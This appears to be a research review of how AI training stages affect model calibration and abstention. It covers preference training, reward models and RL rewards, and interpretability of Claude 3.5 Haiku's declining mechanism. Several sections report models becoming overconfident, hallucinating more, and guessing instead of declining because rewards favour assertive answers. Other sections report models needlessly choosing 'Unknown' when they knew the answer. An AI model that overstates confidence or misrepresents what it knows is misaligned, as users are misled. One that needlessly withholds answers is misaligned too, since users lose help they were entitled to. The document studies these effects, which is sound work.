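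In ordinary instruction tuning, the loss of facts seems modest. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, which was 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs. With the penalty for drifting from the earlier copy, accuracy rose to 85.2%.

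## GPT-4 before and after preference training, and how raters treat doubt

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training (everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant) can make a model's confidence estimates less accurate. The average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 after.

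An overconfident model answers questions it should decline, even if it applies Chow's rule perfectly. Researchers suspect that human raters contribute to overconfidence because they mark down answers that express doubt. Low ratings for doubt would also discourage a model from admitting it when the model's confidence is accurate.

### Reading the chart

The questions came from MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. For each question, the model assigned a probability to each of A, B, C and D. OpenAI sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted the share of options in each bin that were correct. A calibrated model's bars follow the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. The base model's bars lie close to the diagonal, but the assistant's do not.

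The expected calibration error summarizes such a chart in one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives another 40 at 50% confidence and gets 50% right. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points. Researchers compute it in slightly different ways, so values from different papers aren't strictly comparable.

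An average can hide large errors at the confident end, where they do the most harm. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) includes a similar chart based on US medical licensing questions. Where GPT-4's confidence averaged 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At similar confidence, the older GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. If a right answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 9, GPT-4 would gain about 0.3 points per answer on average, and GPT-3.5 would lose about 3.5.

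OpenAI's chart doesn't show how often either version of GPT-4 would have answered "I don't know", because the questions didn't offer that option. It also compares the model only before and after all of post-training, so it doesn't show whether preference training or the supervised fine-tuning before it worsened the model's calibration.

### Why maximising reward sharpens confidence

Suppose everything a model has learned supports answer A with a probability of 70% and answer B with 30%, and that these figures are accurate. Let q be the probability the model gives to A. In pretraining, its average loss is

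$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The model does best by reporting the odds as they are. Now suppose reinforcement learning pays 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which keeps rising until q reaches 1. The model does best by always giving A, and its output probabilities then no longer contain the 30% chance that A is wrong. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, describe the same contrast: reinforcement learning moves probability to the most preferred answers and has no reason to match how often each is right.

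Developers usually avoid this extreme by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. If β is the weight of that penalty, the model scores best by multiplying its starting odds by e raised to the reward difference divided by β. With the difference here of 0.4 and a β of 0.2, odds of 7 to 3 become about 17 to 1, a probability of roughly 95%.

This kind of distortion may be reversible. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested assistants that Anthropic had trained with human feedback. The assistants' calibration looked very poor, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it on three separate tests. Temperature, T, flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. At a T of 2.5, 95% confidence in one of two options becomes about 76%.

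One temperature setting can work for every question only if training sharpened the model's confidence in much the same way on all of them. In that case, the model still contains the information it needs to decline. For example, a penalty of 3 for wrong answers sets the confidence threshold at 75%, so a base model that is 70% confident should decline. If training sharpens that 70% to 89%, the model should answer under the same rule, and a temperature of 2.5 brings its confidence back to 70%. But temperature never changes which answer is most probable, so a developer would still have to add the rule for declining.

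Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo. People rarely set temperature for this purpose. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), they mostly adjust it by hand to make text more or less varied.

### Newer models

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent test, supports both the chart and the explanation. The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. They asked the models trivia and mathematics questions that needed a written answer. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in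 the largest group.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the assistants were not, and most of these were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss. Kalai and colleagues argued similarly that pretraining keeps δ small. If a base model were regularly overconfident, lowering its confidence would be an easy way to reduce the loss, so pretraining should correct it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, so it should also leave calibration mostly intact, but there is no such guarantee for preference training.

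The base version of Mistral 7B and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization. This fills part of the gap in OpenAI's chart by showing that most of the loss of calibration happened at the preference stage, though in only one small model.

Reasoning step by step also disturbed calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts reached a different one. Assistants that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder ones. In these tests, then, post-training usually but not always led to overconfidence.

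### Asking the model how sure it is

If an assistant's output probabilities are distorted, a user can ask it for a percentage instead. Tian and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which test common misconceptions. Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. They then asked the models for one answer with a probability, or for several guesses with a probability for each.

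These are the calibration errors for GPT-4:

| Questions | Share of ten attempts | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated on all three sets, but on the two harder ones it improved greatly only when GPT-4 listed alternatives first. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong. Asking for four guesses also reduced calibration error on all three sets for ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Claude 1 gained least, and its single stated percentages were less well calibrated than the share of attempts on SciQ and TruthfulQA.

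Better calibration also didn't always make a model's confidence more useful for deciding when to decline a question. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate the remaining answers become as a model drops its least confident ones, using a score where higher is better. On TriviaQA, Llama 2's stated percentages were closer to its actual accuracy on average than its sampled confidence was, with less than half the calibration error (0.071 against 0.151). But they were worse at picking out the wrong answers, scoring 0.793 against 0.865 on the second measure.

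### What raters miss when an answer sounds sure

In the first experiment of *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would do better to answer wrongly than to refuse. However, "refusal" here covered any unhelpful "I can't help with that", whether or not the reason was uncertainty.

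For the second experiment, they had five models write in different styles. A hidden instruction told the model either to sound authoritative and persuasive or to "respond in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers looked for factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset of 300 texts themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of texts in which each group found a factual error:

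| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which had the most by the researchers' count. The researchers' percentages are imprecise because the 300 texts were spread over five styles, with about 60 in each, so a quarter of a style's texts is only 15. The small samples can't explain the wide gap between the crowdworkers' and researchers' results for assertive texts, but they make the difference in true error rates between cautious and assertive texts less certain. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that cautious texts tended to be shorter, which left less room for errors.

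Assertiveness and overall quality scores were also correlated, at 0.68. Better texts might sound more assertive, so this correlation alone doesn't show that raters reward an assertive tone.

### Hedges in preference data

If raters dislike doubt, that should show in the comparisons used to train reward models. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for hedges such as "I'm not sure" or "maybe". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). So the raters preferred plain statements with no comment on their reliability to expressions of either doubt or certainty.

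These differences are statistically significant but small. People and models tend to hedge when they know less, so hedged texts may have lost because they were worse answers rather than because they expressed doubt.

Readers also take plain statements as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening of an AI's reply to a hard question about a capital city and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. When a reply expressed certainty, they relied on it nearly 90% of the time, and they relied on plain statements about as often. When a reply was hedged, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. A model that learns to drop its hedges therefore sounds confident to users even when it doesn't express certainty.

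### From a preference to a reward

Reward models turn such choices into numbers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score, r, and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

In an invented example, 100 raters compare two replies to a question about someone's birthday. One reply gives a wrong date, and the other is "I'm not sure". Nobody checks the date, and 75 raters choose the reply that gives it. The score difference that fits these choices is ln(75/25), or about 1.1, in favour of the wrong date.

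Suppose an assistant starts out giving each of these replies half the time. With a drift penalty β of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the false date by e^(1.1/0.5), or about 9, so the assistant ends up saying "I'm not sure" 10% of the time.

The scores also imply an error penalty. In units where a correct answer is worth 1 point more than declining, it is

$$L = \frac{r_{\text{unsure}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{unsure}}}.$$

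Raters who don't check can't tell a right date from a wrong one, so the right date also scores 1.1 above "I'm not sure". L is then −1, meaning a wrong answer earns the same full point as a right one, so guessing scores higher than declining however unsure the model is. If raters are careful, and 95% of them prefer a right date to "I'm not sure" while 90% prefer "I'm not sure" to a wrong date, the score differences are 2.94 and 2.20. L is then about 0.75, and the model should decline whenever its confidence is below 43%. The same training method can therefore encourage either guessing or declining, depending on whether raters catch the errors.

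### Reward models that favour confidence

Reward models can penalise doubt far more heavily than the preference data seem to justify. Zhou and colleagues scored short replies about capital cities with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. If "9% less often" means that plain texts won 54.5% of comparisons in the preference data and hedged ones 45.5%, the matching difference is only about 0.2. The test used very short replies on one topic, so the penalty may be smaller for the longer texts that reward models usually score.

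In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor stated confidence regardless of answer quality. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models, and added a line to each answer stating a random confidence score from 0 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the same answer with a high score (7 to 10) over a low one (0 to 3), even when it was the worse answer of its pair. Since only the random score differed, answer quality can't explain the preference.

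Assistants trained with such preferences also reported high confidence. Using multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, Leng and colleagues tested two models before and after preference training. The models' confidence scores were spread out before the training and mostly near the top of the scale afterward.

They propose two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on answers with random confidence scores attached, so that it prefers high confidence on the better answer of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

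$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5).$$

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence line, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If an answer scores 1 point above average, full confidence adds a point to its reward and zero confidence subtracts one. If it scores 1 point below average, full confidence subtracts a point and zero confidence adds one.

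These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning first:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| Corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| Adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

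Both corrections reduced the calibration error without lowering accuracy. The last column, which gives the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, barely changed; 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The corrected models stated lower confidence overall, which brought it closer to their accuracy, but it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A rule for declining to answer based on stated confidence would still reject right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

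Both corrections also rely on the reward model or the preference data, rather than the true answers, to decide which answers deserve confidence. A false answer that raters like would therefore still earn a reward for high confidence. Later methods check answers against the truth when they reward confidence.

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but the table shows that Llama 3's calibration error fell in nine of their twelve comparisons. The error probably fell because accuracy rose while stated confidence was already near its maximum. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and the error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, adding accuracy and error gives its average stated confidence, which was about 98% before training and nearly 100% after. Calibration error can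 therefore fall even when a model has become even less willing to express doubt.

### Does this make models decline less?

There is good evidence that preference training often distorts confidence, and that some reward models penalise expressions of doubt whatever the quality of the answer. The claim that these effects make models abstain less is an inference, because none of these experiments counted "I don't know" replies before and after preference training while holding everything else fixed.

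Zhou and colleagues came closest when they compared the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of training. Base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and models trained with human feedback did the reverse. But the prompts mostly asked the models to express how certain they were, and hedging an answer is different from saying "I don't know".

In Hosking and colleagues' data, however, the only one of five models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, Llama 2 13B Chat, refused most often, in 9.7% of its replies across all styles. The others refused in 3.5% to 9.5% of theirs. The models also differed in base model and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. Not all of Llama 2's refusals were admissions of ignorance, either. When asked how to make sloe gin, it replied that doing so at home might be illegal and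 that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients.

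## One model followed through its training stages

Putting the same questions to successive versions, or checkpoints, of one model is the most direct way to find out how assistant training affects abstention. Few developers release the intermediate checkpoints, but the Allen Institute for AI did for Tulu 3, a family of assistants it made from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested every version and found that the finished assistants declined to answer more unanswerable questions than the base models did.

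AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six types. Some have no known answer (which country will host the 2050 Olympics?), and some rest on a false premise (do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?). Some have answers that changed after the model's training data ended, and others depend on personal opinion. The last two types lack a detail, either in the background material (a maths problem without its numbers) or in the question (the answer depends on a country the user hasn't named).

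The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues count more than "I don't know" as abstaining. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out that leopards have no wings also counts. Another language model judges each reply, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. These are the averages for Tulu 3, with accuracy measured on answerable questions:

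| Version | Recall, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Recall, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Preference training raised recall the most, by 10 points at both sizes, although raters' dislike of doubt might lead us to expect a fall. The last stage, which used maths problems and instructions that a program can check, lowered recall by 1 or 2 points. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a degradation, but a change that small is weak evidence by itself. Meta's own assistants, which went through repeated rounds of fine-tuning and preference training, also had higher recall than their base models, at 66% against 44% for the 8B model and 64% against 49% for the 70B model.

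Some of Tulu's gain may come from practice on similar questions, because its post-training data include the training half of the CoCoNot dataset and AbstentionBench includes the test half. The gain was also uneven. On questions with missing background material, Tulu's recall fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few questions of that type. This would fit the experiments of Gekhman and Kang, in which the training answers determined when a model declined.

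### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

A model can learn to recognize questions that nobody can answer without getting better at noticing gaps in its own knowledge. If a question asks who will host the 2050 Olympics, the wording is enough to show that nobody knows. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday does have a known answer, and nothing in the wording shows that the model lacks it.

Tulu 3 seems to be a case of this. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 1,000 short, answerable factual questions to the fine-tuned, preference-trained and final checkpoints of four open models. The prompt told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. The Tulu 3 8B checkpoints abstained on only 5–6% of the questions, so the preference stage that added 10 points of recall on AbstentionBench made almost no difference here. The Olmo 3 7B checkpoints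 abstained on 48–70%. Tulu's low rate wasn't due to knowing more, since none of the 12 checkpoints got more than 61% right when forced to answer every question.

Moon also measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy. It rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues had found that one small model lost calibration at this stage. Moon's result extends the finding to four training recipes, though some of them share much of their data.

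False answers can increase at this stage too. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), ordinary direct preference optimization raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B from 18.2% to 23.8% and that of Gemma-2-2B from 9.8% to 14.2%. Preference training can therefore teach a model to decline questions that look unanswerable while making it more confident, and more often wrong, on other questions.

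### Choosing "Unknown" when the answer is available

AbstentionBench mostly measures whether models decline to answer when they should. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models decline needlessly, using 1,000 logic problems. Each problem has a list of facts and a hypothesis that is either true or false given those facts. Half came from FLD, a set of artificial proofs of up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which is written in everyday language.

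Three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) averaged 79.4% accuracy when the only options were "True" and "False". When the prompt also offered "Unknown", they chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell to 59.5%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it on 69.4% of the FLD problems. The extra option mattered much less on four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, where no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any dataset.

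The 34.5% can't be attributed to instruction tuning, because Ling and colleagues tested these three models only in their finished form. They also accessed the models through a partner company's servers, where they report that the models performed very differently from the public versions. To measure the effect of instruction tuning, they compared base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes. At the two smaller sizes, the tuned models were more accurate than the base models but also chose "Unknown" more often. On the FLD problems, tuning added 0.8 to 1.5 points of wrong "Unknown" answers for each point of accuracy it added. At the two larger sizes, the difference in how often tuned and base models chose "Unknown" nearly disappeared, because the tuned models chose it less often as they grew and the base models chose it more often.

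To separate the effects of the training stages, Ling and colleagues compared three versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and RL-Zero, which had reinforcement learning directly on the base model. They measured each model's odds of "UNKNOWN" against the two other permitted answers, with and without "UNKNOWN" in the list of options, rather than having the models generate answers. At the network's final layer, listing the option raised the logarithm of the odds by 5.4 in the base model, 11.7 in the fine-tuned model and 0.6 in RL-Zero. If the logarithms are natural, the odds rose about 220-fold, 120,000-fold and 1.8-fold.

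Ling and colleagues conclude that the habit comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning, but their results could also reflect how well the model follows instructions. A model that has learned to follow instructions gives almost no probability to an answer that isn't on the list, so adding the answer produces a huge rise in its probability even if the model still seldom picks it. The probe measures how strongly each version responds to the option. Measuring how often it abstains would require counting its answers. RL-Zero is also a separate branch from the base model, so its small shift doesn't show what reinforcement learning does to a model that has already been through fine-tuning.

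"Unknown" may also not have been an admission of uncertainty. In a logic problem it means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis, which is a claim about the problem, and here a wrong one. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen it, the explanations cited the problem rather than the models' own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" hardly changed how often models chose the third option, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But the FLD prompt still included the question of whether the hypothesis was true, false or undetermined, so a model could easily infer what "Cerulean" meant.

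The models did know some of the answers they withheld. Asked again without the third option, they got about 66% of these problems right, where guessing would give 50%. If they knew a share α and guessed the rest, then

$$\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = 0.66,$$

so α is about 32%. Even this may be a little high as an estimate of what they knew the first time, because the second prompt told them to pay more attention and that reasoning could settle the question. Nor did they choose "Unknown" blindly. On problems that really were undetermined, they chose it 85.1% of the time.

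### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary assistants from which their developers had made them:

| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B | 43% | 80% |

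Recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points. The paper reports the average as 24%, meaning percentage points; the models lost about a third of their original abstentions. Recall fell even in mathematics, where reasoning training helps most. Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of standard maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 tokens up to 4,096, improved its accuracy on answerable problems but didn't change its recall on one set of school problems and lowered it on another.

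Both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions from a stronger model, without any reinforcement learning of their own. They may have copied a readiness to answer that the stronger model got from reinforcement learning, but the comparison can't establish that. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had large-scale reinforcement learning, and several models that imitate R1. It reports that they hallucinated much more on three benchmarks than counterparts without reasoning training. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is an exception to the pattern, with a recall of 66% on AbstentionBench, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

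OpenAI's own figures drew attention to the problem in April 2025. The company's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two successors to o1, included results on PersonQA, an internal test of facts about people. If both published rates are shares of all the questions, the remainder is the share on which the model gave no definite answer:

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
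| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

According to OpenAI, o3 made more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. Per 100 questions, it gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more false ones. If a correct answer earns 1 point, o3 therefore scores higher than o1 only when a false answer loses less than about 0.7 points. OpenAI expected o4-mini to know less because it is a smaller model. The three models, all now old, are separate products that differ in many ways, and OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause of these results.

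### How a right-or-wrong reward discourages declining

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1, makes the incentive easy to work through. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, the difference between its reward, r, and the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

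The original method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor.

In a group of 8 answers, for example, 2 might be right, 3 wrong and 3 "I don't know". Each right answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average is 0.25.

| Reply | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
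| Wrong | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

On this question, training discourages each "I don't know" exactly as much as each wrong answer. But right and wrong answers are both attempts, and the advantages of the five attempts add up to +0.75, while those of the three abstentions add up to −0.75. To the extent that the model learns when to attempt an answer separately from which answer to give, it learns to attempt more. In general, with R right answers and D abstentions in a group of G, the totals are +RD/G for attempting and −RD/G for abstaining.

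The formula also shows when training puts no pressure on the model to guess. If no answer in the group is right, every reward equals the average of zero and nothing changes. A model that guesses an unknown birthday at random has about a 2% chance of getting even one of eight guesses right, so questions like that hardly ever push it towards guessing. The pressure comes from questions on which guesses are sometimes right, such as a maths problem the model solves one time in four, and it has to spread from there to questions the model has almost no chance of getting right. A model that has stopped declining also gets no signal for or against declining, because none of its eight answers is an abstention. The method called TruthRL removes the tie between declining and making a mistake by giving declining the higher reward.

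### Refusals before and after reinforcement learning

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether the pressure spreads. They trained four small open models, three from the Qwen 2.5 family and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They used proximal policy optimization, which compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average, but with the same reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

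They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 school maths problems, 1,032 factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", and 246 altered competition problems. All four models refused less often after the training on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the school problems before the training and 8% after. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and test, the final refusal rate was 2% or less. Even before the training, refusal rates averaged at most about 20%, and the training removed most of those refusals. The training problems were all mathematical, so the fall in refusals on factual questions is good evidence that training in one subject can make models readier to answer in another.

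The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and reward only "I don't know" on those. OpenAI's o3-mini made the unanswerable problems by altering real ones. In one original, someone writes consecutive whole numbers, starting at 1, on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 and 7/17. The altered version omits the starting number. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained on the mixture found that many sets would fit and answered "I don't know".

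The table gives results after ordinary training and after training with the 10% mixture. The first three columns of figures are refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of solvable school problems.

| Model | School maths | Factual | Altered competition | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
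| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training, probably because it almost never produced "I don't know" and so was almost never rewarded for it. As the share of unanswerable problems grew, refusals tended to rise further but accuracy on solvable problems tended to fall. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems to about 45% when they were half the training set.

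Shi and colleagues see the jump on factual questions as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but their tests can't distinguish that from over-abstention. All the factual questions were unanswerable and the only answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on them. The training data may also have taught some over-abstention. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered, about 87% were correctly altered, so roughly one in eight may have rewarded the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

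*Abstain-R1* (2026) did count false refusals. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and compared it with a version trained to imitate written examples based on the same questions. The imitation-trained version declined the most unanswerable questions, but it also had the highest false-refusal rate of the trained versions and lost accuracy on answerable questions. Reinforcement learning gave the better balance. The damage Shi and colleagues measured therefore comes from what the training rewards, and the same kind of training can increase abstention if abstaining is rewarded on some questions.

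### Which stages raise abstention and which lower it

On unanswerable questions, the finished Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3 assistants abstained more than their base models at both sizes, which contradicts the simple claim that assistant training makes models decline less. The individual stages have different effects, and the evidence is clearer for some stages than for others.

The effect of supervised fine-tuning varies. It raised recall in the larger Tulu model, left it unchanged in the smaller one, and made Olmo 3 respond far more strongly to an "Unknown" option. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found the reverse on questions about when events happened. Fine-tuning turned overcautious models into overconfident ones, which answered too many unanswerable questions even when the training included examples of abstaining. The content of the training examples probably explains more of this variation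 than the method does.

The results for preference training conflict only if abstention is treated as a single skill, because an assistant can get better at pointing out a false premise without getting better at declining to give a birthday it doesn't know. Tulu's recall on unanswerable questions rose by 10 points, while its abstention on ordinary factual questions stayed at 5–6%. Overconfidence rose across Moon's four recipes.

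Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward usually lowers abstention, but the effect ranges from 1 or 2 points in Tulu to the loss of nearly all refusals in the models Shi and colleagues trained. *When Silence Is Golden* reports a partial exception, in which reinforcement learning increased correct abstention on an easy set of questions and reduced it on a hard one. The main reasons to blame this stage for guessing are Shi's before-and-after tests and the arithmetic of the reward, since the reasoning models in AbstentionBench learned by imitation and OpenAI's models differ in more than their training method.

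Comparisons across these experiments are rough, because the wording of a prompt can matter more than a training stage. When Moon added one line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", average abstention across the 12 checkpoints rose from 20% to 91%. By comparison, no training stage in Tulu 3 changed recall by more than 10 points.

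## What happens inside a model that answers when it should decline

Some researchers study a model's internal activity to find out why it declines one question and answers another, because counting its replies shows only how often it declines. They then change that activity and check whether the reply changes too.

### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so they trained a substitute network whose 30 million units, called features, are easier to interpret. One feature might be active on text about sports, another on first names. For a given prompt, they traced how the features affected each other and the first word of the reply. The substitute is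 an imperfect copy, so they tested their explanations by raising or lowering the same features in Haiku itself.

When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, it apologised and declined. The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. Other features, which respond to almost any conversation between a human and an assistant, switch this group on. Haiku therefore declines by default in a conversation and answers only if something suppresses the "can't answer" features. For Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppressed them. For Batkin, those features did not, and "unknown name" features made declining even more likely.

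Without the chat format, Haiku guesses. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues describe this as Haiku operating as a base model, but the weights were those of the finished assistant. Assistant training therefore left the guessing from pretraining in place, and seems to have added a way of declining that depends on the chat format.

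The default can also fail within a conversation. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their own team, it declined. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Changing the features had these effects:

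| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Lower "known answer" | Sometimes replies with words like "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Raise "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Raise "known answer" | Hallucinates |
| A paper by Karpathy | Lower "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

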